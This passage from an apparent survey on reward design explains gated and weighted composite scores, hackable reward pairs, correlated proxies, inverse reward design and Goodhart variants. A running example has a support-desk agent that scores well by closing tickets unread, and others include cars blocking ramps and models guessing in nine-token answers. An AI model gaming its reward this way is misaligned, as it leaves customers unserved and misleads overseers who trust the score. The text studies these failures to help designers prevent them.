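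The gated score was R_P·(1 + R_A)/2, where R_P is 1 for a correct answer and R_A is 1 for an answer that earns the auxiliary reward. When that reward is for brevity, a wrong answer gets 0 regardless of its length, a correct long answer gets 0.5 and a correct short one gets 1. Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, this score makes the real attempt win from any starting point as long as ρ is above 0. In the brevity experiment, the gated score cut the average length by 44% compared with correctness alone, but lowered pass@4 by about five points. On programming tasks with a reward for speed, Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.595 with the gate, 0.593 with correctness alone and 0.350 with the equal sum. The programs ran about a tenth faster with the gate than with correctness alone.

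Several methods described earlier use the same idea. Fang and Sun penalise tool calls only when the answer is correct, and Wang and colleagues got their best critic by rewarding similarity only when the critic's verdict was right.

To use a gate, the designer must know which reward to trust. Li and colleagues propose training briefly on each reward alone and trusting the one that changes the model's behaviour least. This method picked correctness in every setting they tried, but they acknowledge that a small change in behaviour does not guarantee a good reward. The trial runs also require extra computing. The method assumes a single primary reward, and their proofs cover only the case of two rewards, each either earned or not.

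The experiments may also exaggerate how easily a brevity reward overrides correctness. Answers in the main mathematics runs could not exceed 512 tokens, and Qwen3-4B averaged 497 before training, so many of its solutions were probably cut off. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the 30-billion-parameter model still learned unstable shortcuts under the brevity reward, but it finished at 57.9% accuracy, compared with 70.8% when trained on correctness alone.

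### Secondary signals with a limited weight

Google Cloud recommends a small weight where Li and colleagues found it unreliable. AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score well. If the score were only the number of matches a game-playing program wins, many versions would tie and the search would stall. The guide therefore adds a secondary signal:

score = matches won + w·(points scored / points possible), with w < 1

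The fraction never exceeds 1, so the points can never outweigh an extra win and only break ties. The guide warns that with a larger weight AlphaEvolve would optimise for points even if that meant fewer wins.

This guarantee depends on wins coming in whole steps. If the support desk handles 100 tickets, V changes in steps of 0.01. For one more resolved ticket to outweigh everything else, the other terms together must span less than 0.01. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which trains search agents, gives a weaker guarantee. It scores the answer from 0 to 1 and adds up to 0.25 for progress in finding the right documents. A perfect answer always outranks a worthless one, but an answer scoring 0.5 can outrank one scoring 0.6.

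The guarantee also covers only the order of the scores. That is enough for a search that keeps the highest scorers, but GRPO rescales the differences within each group. When every attempt in a group gets the same answer score, the bonus determines which attempts the training encourages. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* treats this as an advantage, because the agent can learn from problems it has not yet solved. The choice of secondary signal may therefore matter more than its weight, since finding the right documents usually helps an agent to answer, but writing nine tokens does not help a model to solve a mathematics problem.

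### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

Gates and small weights help when one objective clearly comes first. When several objectives matter about equally, a weighted sum has a different weakness. Suppose an agent can behave in three ways, which score (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) on two objectives. None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front, the set of undominated options.

Let w be the weight on the first objective and 1 − w the weight on the second. The options (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) then score 1 + 8w, 4 and 9 − 8w. (4, 4) beats (9, 1) only if w is below 0.375, and beats (1, 9) only if w is above 0.625. No weight meets both conditions, so one of the extremes always has the highest weighted sum. On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the other two points, where the front bends inwards. (4, 4) would score highest under either the minimum or the geometric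 mean.

This is a loss if the designer cares about each result, but not if only long-run totals matter. An agent that alternates between (9, 1) and (1, 9) averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives, so the weighted sum misses nothing of value when the objectives are totals. But if the objectives are the speed and accuracy of each reply to a customer, a decent reply every time is better than alternating between careless and very late ones.

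### Whether one reward is enough

Researchers disagree about how much a single number can express. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising a scalar reward, a single number at each step, could account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They argued that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that weighted combinations miss some compromises when the front of best trade-offs bends inward, and that no scalar can, in general, represent a strict order of priority. Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that earns a point for each round pebble and learns to use tools, persuade people and build a company to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues also objected on safety grounds, comparing this agent to the thought experiment in which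 a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a reward can express. If the reward at each step may depend only on the latest experience, the preferences must meet five conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two outcomes, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
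- **Transitivity:** a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** a designer who prefers A to B still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal indifference:** putting the same step before two histories may shrink the preference between them by a fixed factor, but cannot reverse it.

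The first four conditions are the standard ones for expected utility in economics. They are enough on their own if the reward is allowed to depend on the whole history.

Strict limits can violate these conditions. Suppose a support desk wants to resolve as many tickets as possible while keeping the average complaint rate at or below 10%. Policy A resolves 50 tickets an hour with 10% complaints, and policy B resolves 80 with 12%. The company must prefer A because B breaks the limit. Now suppose the desk runs either policy half the time and policy C, which resolves 40 tickets an hour with no complaints, the other half. The mix with A resolves 45 tickets an hour with 5% complaints, and the mix with B resolves 60 with 6%. Both respect the limit, so the company now prefers the mix with B. This reversal violates independence, so no reward can reproduce the company's preferences.

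Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a related result for a designer whose preferences depend only on the expected total of each of several rewards. If any single step-by-step reward ranks all policies in the designer's order, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. Therefore, except in trivial cases, no single reward gives the same ranking as strict priorities, limits or the minimum of the expected totals.

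This depends on requiring the whole ranking to be right. If the designer only needs one particular policy to come out best, and that policy takes a fixed action in each situation, rewarding those actions always works. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter requirement because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the order of imperfect policies matters. The experiments on brevity support that choice, since nobody using such a score knows the best policy beforehand.

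Some of the limits disappear when a program scores the complete record of a run. In an example adapted from Bowling and colleagues, an agent may be lenient or strict about refunds as long as it treats two queues alike. Suppose leniency earns a in the first queue and c in the second, while strictness earns b and d. The two consistent policies then earn a + c and b + d, and the two inconsistent ones earn a + d and b + c. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the consistent policies cannot both score higher than the inconsistent ones. A program that reads the whole record can check for consistency and give one score at the end.

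The same program can score each run by its worst queue, but it still can't express a preference for fairness on average. If half the runs end at (9, 1) and half at (1, 9), every run scores 1, although each queue averages 5 across the runs. A designer who would be satisfied with those averages needs a method that evaluates many runs together.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can't represent values that a person considers impossible to compare or to trade off at any exchange rate. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, add that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own, because many different sets of numbers express the same preferences. They consider the choice of conditions unfinished and mention recent research on goals such as keeping a running total within a range.

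The critics are right about weighted sums, the usual form of composite score. Their case against single numbers in general is weaker, because a score for a complete run can include gates, minimums and target ranges. None of these theorems helps to decide whether the measurements are any good.

### Keeping the objectives apart

A designer can also keep the measurements separate and choose among the options on the Pareto front. Vamplew and colleagues argue that this makes it easier to change priorities without retraining, explain why an agent made a trade-off and refer unfamiliar trade-offs to a person. AlphaEvolve can keep a running Pareto front and the best program on each measurement, but Google Cloud suggests starting with a single score because it is simpler to debug.

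Keeping the terms separate would not solve the support desk's problem, because empty closure dominates both full work and one-queue work on G, C and B. The Pareto front therefore contains only empty closure and idling. Full work joins it only when the designer adds a measurement such as V.

Separate results can help whoever is improving the agent. In MoMHa, the coding agent that rewrites the harness receives the accuracy, safety and token use for each example, along with records of the runs. The program uses the combined score only to rank the candidates. When Mukherjee and Tanjim replaced the records with scores, the overall result fell from 0.611 to 0.604 and safety fell from 0.781 to 0.754. Both drops are small, and each domain had only 50 test examples.

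Pursuing the objectives one after another did worse. A version that improved accuracy first and then cut tokens reached 0.584 and used 95 more tokens per example. Mukherjee and Tanjim explain that the first stage settled the harness's structure, so the second could no longer replace two checking calls with one that ran only when the model was unsure. This suggests keeping the measurements visible while considering them together.

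Considering the criteria together is also difficult when the feedback is text. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) used language models to improve the prompt of a judge that rates summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. When one model wrote feedback on all four criteria at once, its advice became vaguer, falling from 9.0 to 3.7 on a 10-point scale of how closely it addressed a single criterion. Separate feedback only partly solved the problem. Prompts specialised for one criterion each achieved an average correlation of 0.305 with human ratings, but combining their instructions into one prompt lowered it to 0.220, below the 0.284 of the plain prompt the researchers started with.

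Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, show how much a single score can hide. They asked language models to rewrite texts and measured four properties of each text: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each property runs from 0 to 1, so a text becomes a point in four dimensions. The steering error is the distance between the point the user asked for and the point the model reached. It has two parts:

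- **Miscalibration** is the error along the requested direction, divided by the distance the user asked for.
- **Orthogonality** is the error at right angles to that direction, divided by the distance the text actually moved. It measures side effects.

Suppose a text scores 0.4 on both difficulty and formality, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with formality unchanged. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.8. A score for difficulty alone would show two-thirds of the requested change. The miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33, but the orthogonality is 0.4/0.45, or 0.89, because most of the movement was in formality.

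The main test used 64 texts with 32 goals each. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the target levels at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, the best of the models tested, but even its movement was typically mostly at right angles to the requested change. Larger models were better at changing a property by the right amount but still had large side effects. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

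Adding instructions, such as to change nothing else, made little difference. Best-of-n sampling, which kept the rewrite with the lowest steering error, worked well but took a lot of computation. Its success suggests that the models could produce suitable texts but seldom did so on the first attempt. Chang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reduce the steering error on difficulty and formality alone. It did about as well as choosing the best of 128 rewrites, though some side effects remained. The training signal was a single number, but it included the properties that the user wanted to leave unchanged.

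## What it means for a score to track the designer's intent

Chang and colleagues could measure how far a rewritten text was from the request because the request was a set of four numbers. Designers rarely give an agent such exact instructions, so it is often unclear what a score should track. People use the word "intent" for at least three things.

A score can track the goal as written. The support agent is told to resolve the tickets fairly across all three queues, and the goal-similarity term G compares the agent's report with those words. A score can also track what the designer meant by the words. "Resolve" meant that the customer's problem goes away, and "fairly" perhaps meant that no queue waits much longer than the others. If "resolved" is also the name of a status in the ticket system, an agent that closes every ticket without reading it satisfies the goal literally but doesn't do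 what the designer meant.

Intent can also mean what the designer would endorse on seeing the result. An agent that repairs the billing fault behind half the tickets departs from the plan the designer had in mind, but the designer would probably be pleased. Conversely, an agent might give the queues equal attention, as the designer meant it to, and so leave customers with no service waiting behind customers with questions about invoices. The designer might then decide that "fairly" should have meant something else.

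For most purposes, the designer's endorsement is the best standard, but it depends on what the designer sees. Someone who reads only the closing report might endorse closing a task that was never resolved. Endorsement counts only when it comes from someone who knows the facts and is judging the actual outcome, and that is much harder to collect than a quick approval.

Designers may also be unsure of their own preferences, which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call specification uncertainty in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Even a designer who knows every relevant fact may not have specified exactly which outcomes they prefer. Marklund and colleagues assume that the designer could do so given enough time. On this view, what the designer meant is an incomplete version of what they would eventually endorse. The assumption fits less well when people change their minds because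 of what they see, or have no settled preference to discover.

Better wording narrows the gap between the written goal and the others but doesn't close it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) told a model the goal of a simple boat-racing game. The model then scored much higher on a hidden measure of the real task, but still well below a reasoning model that had to infer the goal.

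### Three strengths of tracking

Suppose the designer, knowing all the facts, would rank the four support-desk behaviours in this order: full work, one queue only, idle, empty closure. A score could track that order in three ways:

- It correlates with the true objective on ordinary behaviour. Among the things agents usually do, higher scores tend to go with better results.
- It has the same best policy. The behaviour with the highest score is also the one the designer would rank first.
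- It gives the same order. Every available policy has the rank the designer would give it.

A score that ranks policies in the same order as the designer would also has the same best policy, but a score can have the right best policy and still rank the others wrongly. A score can correlate with the designer's intent on ordinary behaviour without matching either the full ranking or the best policy.

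The original score S passes the test of correlation perfectly if empty closure never occurs. It gives full work 0.36, one queue 0.265 and idleness 0.25, which is the true order, so the rank correlation is 1. Now add empty closure, with its score of 0.66. The usual formula for rank correlation is

1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

where n is the number of behaviours and d is the difference between a behaviour's rank by score and its true rank. Empty closure is three places too high and each of the others is one place too low, so Σd² is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. The correlation is 1 − 72/60, or −0.2. The formula for S has not changed, and neither have the three scores it got right.

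The two repaired scores, which use V, the share of sampled tickets that an independent check finds resolved, do better:

| Score | Rank correlation, first three behaviours | Rank correlation, all four | Highest-scoring behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | −0.2 | Empty closure |
| S + 0.5·V | 1 | 0.4 | Full work |
| V·S | 1 | 0.8 | Full work |

A designer who tested all three scores on ordinary behaviour would have no reason to prefer one. V·S comes closest to the true order, but it still scores empty closure at 0.013 and idleness at 0. An idle agent could raise its score by learning to close tickets unread, which makes customers worse off. This matters whenever training stops before the agent reaches full work.

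In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true order. By that standard, all three scores are misspecified, and probably almost every score in use is too.

### Hackable pairs

How much can a score leave out and still be safe to optimise? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this question a precise form. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The two reward functions are a hackable pair if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

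J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then improves one measure and worsens the other. If no such switch exists, the pair of measures is unhackable. S and the designer's true objective are hackable, because switching from full work to empty closure raises S and makes the outcome worse. They would be unhackable if the agent could choose only from the other three behaviours. Hackability therefore depends on what the agent can do as well as on the score.

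The definition permits ties, which leaves some room for simplification. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen:

| True worth of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Reward for each | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone earns more than the bedroom and kitchen together |
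| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom earn more than the kitchen, which is worth more |

As a rough rule, leaving something out is safe while everything left out matters less in total than any single thing that remains.

The safe rows are safe only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose it can act at random in the top row. If it cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, it earns 0.5 on average and its work is truly worth 0.5. If it cleans only the kitchen, it earns 0, but its work is worth 1. Switching from the kitchen to the random policy raises what the robot earns but lowers what its work is worth, so the pair is now hackable, although neither reward function has changed.

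The main theorem of the paper generalises this. It uses three terms:

- A set of policies is open if, for every policy in it, all policies with slightly different action probabilities are in it too.
- A reward function is trivial on a set if every policy in the set earns the same.
- Two reward functions are equivalent on a set if they put its policies in the same order.

If the available policies contain an open set, then any two reward functions that are non-trivial on those policies and unhackable with respect to each other are equivalent on them. A proxy must therefore rank the policies exactly as the true reward does or score them all equally, or else it will reverse the order of some pair.

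The reason is geometric. A policy's total reward is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a)·F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy does so, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is thus a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function is a direction in the same space. A policy's value is how far it lies in that direction. If two reward functions point in even slightly different directions, some small step goes forwards along one and backwards along the other. An open set has room for a small step in any direction, so it contains both ends of that one.

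The theorem applies to environments with finitely many situations and actions, in which the agent can reach every situation and the reward at each step depends only on the current situation and action. It requires no other assumptions about how the environment works or how training proceeds. The theorem still applies when bad policies are ruled out, because Skalse and colleagues show that the policies within any fixed margin of the best contain an open set, as do the nearly deterministic policies.

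Training changes a language model's output probabilities in small increments, so its policies resemble an open set more than a short list. The match is inexact, since a model's parameters may not permit every combination of probabilities, and many composite scores apply to the whole run rather than to each step. But it would be rash to rely on these exceptions for safety.

By contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that for a finite set of policies, such as a few finished agents, any true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original proof overlooked, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. If they do, a reward function can only rank the policies in one order, reverse that order or tie them all, so no proxy can simplify the true reward without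 contradicting it. The same paper derives the theorem about open sets from a broader one, which also covers agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

The finite result has limited use for a designer because following its proof requires already having the true reward. The proof starts with that reward and gradually changes it until one strict preference becomes a tie.

Skalse and colleagues infer from their theorem that if a designer rewards an agent for a narrow task without describing everything else that people value, the narrow reward and those broader values will invariably form a hackable pair. They also say their definition is arguably too strict. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to find it. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour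 that scores badly but does great good. In their example, there is no need to worry that an agent learning to wash dishes will miss a chance to solve climate change. Two rewards can also be hackable without any hacking happening in practice.

Comparing fewer policies is one way to relax the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to only two, the policy that scores best on the proxy and a reference policy. The theorem about open sets does not apply to a set of two policies, and comparing the optimised agent with a known alternative is closer to what a designer wants to know.

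### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that unhackability is too demanding a standard to distinguish a reasonable proxy from a silly one. Designers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in the behaviour they have seen or imagined, so the paper's definition of reward hacking uses a base policy, such as how people do the job now, as its point of comparison. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy.

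By this standard, a mediocre result that still beats the base policy isn't hacking. Maximising the exact opposite of the true reward isn't hacking either, although the result is bad, because the opposite isn't a proxy for it.

Their clearest example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars travel among human drivers. The true reward is lower total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When the self-driving cars drive much as people do, the two are correlated. But a policy trained to maximise average speed makes the self-driving cars block the ramps onto the highway. Highway traffic then flows freely, which raises the average, while the drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. On the support desk, the base policy might be the behaviour of the company's staff, who sometimes neglect a queue but rarely close a ticket unread. S could correlate well with good service across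 their shifts and still lead an agent optimising it to close tickets without solving the customers' problems.

The remedy is to penalise the agent for moving away from the base policy. Let P be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy and T the gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

T ≥ (P − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how unusual the new policy's behaviour is compared with the base policy's. Each combination of situation and action has a ratio, which is how often the new policy produces it divided by how often the base policy does. χ² is the average of these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

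Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.44, then √((1 − 0.8²) × 1.44) is 0.72, and the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.72)/0.8, or 0.35 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound does not apply if the new policy does something that the base policy never does.

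Developers who train language models on human preferences already use a similar penalty, the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of each ratio rather than the ratio itself. The difference is large for rare behaviour. Suppose an agent makes a single decision and always takes an action that the base policy takes once in a thousand times. The KL divergence is 6.9 and the square root of χ² is about 32. If the base policy takes the action once in a million times, the KL divergence only doubles, to 13.8, while the square root of χ² rises to 1,000. With a KL penalty, a large enough reward can therefore outweigh the penalty even for behaviour that the base policy almost never produces.

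The usual penalty also compares only which actions the policies choose in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by this measure, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also compare how often each policy reaches each situation. This seems important for agents that act over many steps, where small changes add up.

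They tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL, actions only | χ², situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
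| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone was harmful everywhere, and the χ² penalty always prevented the harm. But the penalty keeps the policy close to current practice, so it also rules out improvements that depart far from that practice. In the pandemic simulation, the penalised policy gained about 1 point over the base policy, while training on the true reward gained nearly 10.

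These results probably make the penalties look somewhat better than they would in practice. The researchers tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one that gave the most true reward, but a designer without access to the true reward could not choose the strength this way. For the language model, the researchers used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, and found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

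A designer also has to estimate r. The company could have experts grade a sample of staff shifts and compare the grades with S, but the estimate would miss whatever the experts cannot see. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses such an estimate to train the agent on the worst case among all rewards with the assumed correlation, and reports better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues.

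### The score as evidence about intent

A correlation with past behaviour shows where a score has been reliable, but the agent still treats the score as its goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent should treat the score as evidence about the goal. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works there. The reward is therefore informative about what the designer wants in those situations, but the values it assigns in other situations may be accidental.

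An agent can interpret its reward the way people interpret ordinary speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The listener considers why the speaker chose those words over the alternatives, and the agent can likewise consider why the designer chose this reward.

The method assumes that designers are likely to choose a proxy to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the environment they designed it for. In symbols, with w̃ for the proxy and w for a candidate true objective,

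P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · value under w of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the design environment)

The number β expresses how competent the agent takes the designer to be. Bayes' rule then reverses the question:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) · P(w)

Here P(w) is how plausible the candidate was beforehand. The candidates can include objectives the designer could not have written down as a score. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the possible true objectives can form a different set from the possible proxies, provided the agent can calculate probabilities over them.

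Suppose the support desk's designer tested S only on full work, one-queue work and idleness. Full work scores highest of these on S, and would on V too. Someone who cared about V could easily have written S and been satisfied with the tests, so the agent should regard both as plausible versions of the designer's intent. The agent then discovers empty closure, which scores 0.30 higher than full work on S but 0.68 lower on V. A cautious agent that judges each option by its worst plausible result would stay with full work or ask the designer.

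Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two kinds of robot in a grid world called Lavaland: one takes its reward literally, and the other uses the reward to infer the designer's objective. The designer expects a map of dirt and grass, and rewards the robot for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The test map is 5% lava, which the designer never considered. The literal robot may drive straight through the lava. The other robot goes round it, because the designer would have chosen the same reward whether lava was harmless or deadly, and the robot plans for the worst case.

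Another version has two sensors that always agree in the design environment. On the test map, one sensor reads some squares as the target while the other reads them as grass. The cautious robot heads for a target on which the sensors agree. Composite scores often contain such pairs of measurements, like closed tickets and solved problems, which rise and fall together until an agent finds a way to change one without the other.

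Both of these versions gave the robot a ready-made indicator for lava, which it reliably avoided. In a harder version, it had only raw sensor readings but still mostly avoided the lava. All the methods did considerably worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The cautious robot's inference became harder because it had to work from behaviour planned on terrain the classifier had labelled.

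Caution has a drawback here too, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should ask the designer questions when it is uncertain. A more serious limitation is that the candidate objectives must include one close to the true objective. If every candidate for the support desk is a weighting of G, C and B, all of them score empty closure higher than full work, and the agent cannot infer that the designer wanted problems solved.

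### The argument against maximising a proxy

If a proxy is hackable, optimising it could make things worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) tries to show that optimising a proxy will make things worse if it goes on long enough. The paper models the world as a list of features that people value. More of each feature is better, but resources are limited, so the features can't all be maximised at once. The agent receives a proxy that depends on only some of them.

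One example is a system that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best allocation is 5 of each, for a true value of 20. If the score counts only revenue and engagement, an agent that maximises it ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a true value of about 14.1.

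The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, turns the model into an argument with two premises:

1. Maximising a proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level.
2. It is bad if all those features are at their lowest level.
3. Therefore, maximising a proxy is bad.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the first premise within their model. Suppose the agent settles on a state in which some omitted feature is above its minimum. Reducing that feature slightly frees resources without changing the proxy, and using those resources on a feature that the proxy includes raises the proxy. The agent therefore settled before reaching the proxy's maximum.

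This proof requires the proxy and the use of resources to be continuous and to increase with each feature they depend on, but it does not require people to value the features in the proxy. For example, if the true value is x and the proxy is a feature y that used to correlate with x, maximising y drives x to its minimum. Neth suggests this as one explanation of why correlations disappear under optimisation.

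The premise is less secure outside the model. In the model, every feature competes with every other for resources, but some real features help each other. If solving a customer's problem prevents three more tickets next week, a cost term measured over a month gives the agent a reason to solve it, even though the score has no term for solving problems. Features do compete in the case of empty closure, however, because reading a ticket uses tokens that the agent could save.

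The second premise is harder to establish, because if the omitted features hardly matter, gaining more of the others may justify losing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rely on a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of true value, the states that reach this level with the available resources form a closed and bounded set when any lower limits on the features are ignored. Roughly, changing the features far enough in any direction either exceeds the available resources or brings true value below that level.

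Given Compactness, they prove that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually lowers the true value below any given level, as long as an omitted feature can fall far enough. Conversely, if this result is true for every incomplete proxy, Compactness must hold.

Neth shows with a small example how much depends on how far the feature can fall. There are two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. Neither can go below 0, and the resources limit them to

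2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The true value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximising the proxy leads to y = 0 and 2^x = 19, so x is about 4.25, and this is also the true value. Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point:

| Starting point | True value at the start | True value after maximising x | Loss compared with the start | Loss compared with the best state |
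|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 1.75 | 2.40 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | −0.25 (a gain) | 2.40 |

Compactness holds in both rows, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up slightly better off. This result depends on y having a lower limit of 0. If y could fall to −5, the agent would lower it that far to raise x by a further 0.07, and the true value would end at about −0.68. Compactness alone therefore doesn't show that maximising a proxy does harm in a particular case.

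Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it excludes any measure of value with a lowest possible level. Neth replaces x + y with a function that squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 and keeps all outcomes in the same order. Compactness fails for this function, but maximising x still leads to the same state, which ranks just as low as before. Compactness can't be the real explanation, because it can fail without any change in preferences.

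Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, holds if every truly best state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Together with the first premise, this means that maximising the proxy never leads to a best state. The requirement is modest because it needs only some idea of what the best states are like, not an exact measure of value. But the conclusion doesn't imply that maximising the proxy is worse than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, yet maximising x from (2, 2) is still better than doing nothing.

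Actual Balance holds in the present state if some omitted feature is above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse. Maximising the proxy must then end in a loss. The condition holds at (3, 3), where the true value is 6 and no state with y = 0 exceeds 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. More papers of slightly less significance might be a good trade, but if the significance of each paper falls to the minimum, no number of papers makes up for it.

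Marklund and colleagues similarly distinguish results that are merely below the best possible from results that are worse than deploying no agent. They reserve "catastrophic" for a much larger loss that undoes much of what people have built up. A robot that knocks over a vase causes harm but not a catastrophe. Actual Balance establishes harm in this ordinary sense, but not how large the harm is.

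Actual Balance makes the argument valid, but given the first premise, it comes close to stating the conclusion. Neth supports it by suggesting that the world is already fairly well-rounded and that there is some reason for the way things are. This is persuasive for a support desk where competent staff now solve most problems, since no gain in brevity or evenness would compensate for solving none. It is less persuasive where the present state is poor. A designer has to judge each case, which requires knowing something about the true objective.

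The losses in the table also help determine how much to spend on better measurement. In Neth's example, replacing the proxy with the true objective is worthwhile from either starting point if it costs less than 2.40, the loss compared with the best state. Someone at (2, 2) could therefore gain from using the proxy but gain more by paying to replace it.

The basic model leaves out uncertainty and other agents with their own goals, and it attributes every change in the world to the optimiser. Neth considers ways to change the proxy or stop optimising in time, but the theorem describes only where optimisation ends, and real training usually stops well before any maximum.

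In the short run, the true value can rise. At (2, 2) the agent has unused resources and could raise x to 4 without changing y, which would raise the true value from 4 to 6. After that, each gain in x requires a cut in y, and the true value falls to 4.25. From (3, 3), the same path raises the true value from 6 to 6.58 before it falls. The model does not require an agent to take this path, and even on this path the proxy rises throughout, so someone who watches only x can't tell when to stop.

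## How optimisation separates a score from its purpose

The true objective can fall as a proxy score rises. Whether it does, and how soon, depends on the errors in the proxy and the search method used to find high scores. The same amount of optimisation can be harmless with one kind of error and cause severe harm with another.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. Later work on AI often uses this division. One example is *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on.

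Regressional Goodhart arises because a score only partly measures the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player. On the support desk, a designer might collect many closing reports and keep the one with the highest goal similarity. A report can score well because the work was good or because it happens to share words with the goal. The top-scoring report has usually benefited from both, so the work is less good than the score suggests.

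Extremal Goodhart arises when optimisation pushes behaviour outside the range in which the score and the goal were correlated. Among ordinary solutions to a mathematics problem, a shorter one may be better, because a model that has made a mistake tends to ramble. But the brevity reward that Li and colleagues studied shortened a model's solutions to about nine tokens, at which length the model was guessing.

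In the causal variant, the score is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Suppose the three queues have similar closure rates whenever the agent handles every kind of ticket well. Similar rates are then a sign of good service. But an agent can also make the rates similar by holding back work in the two faster queues, which does not help customers in the slow one.

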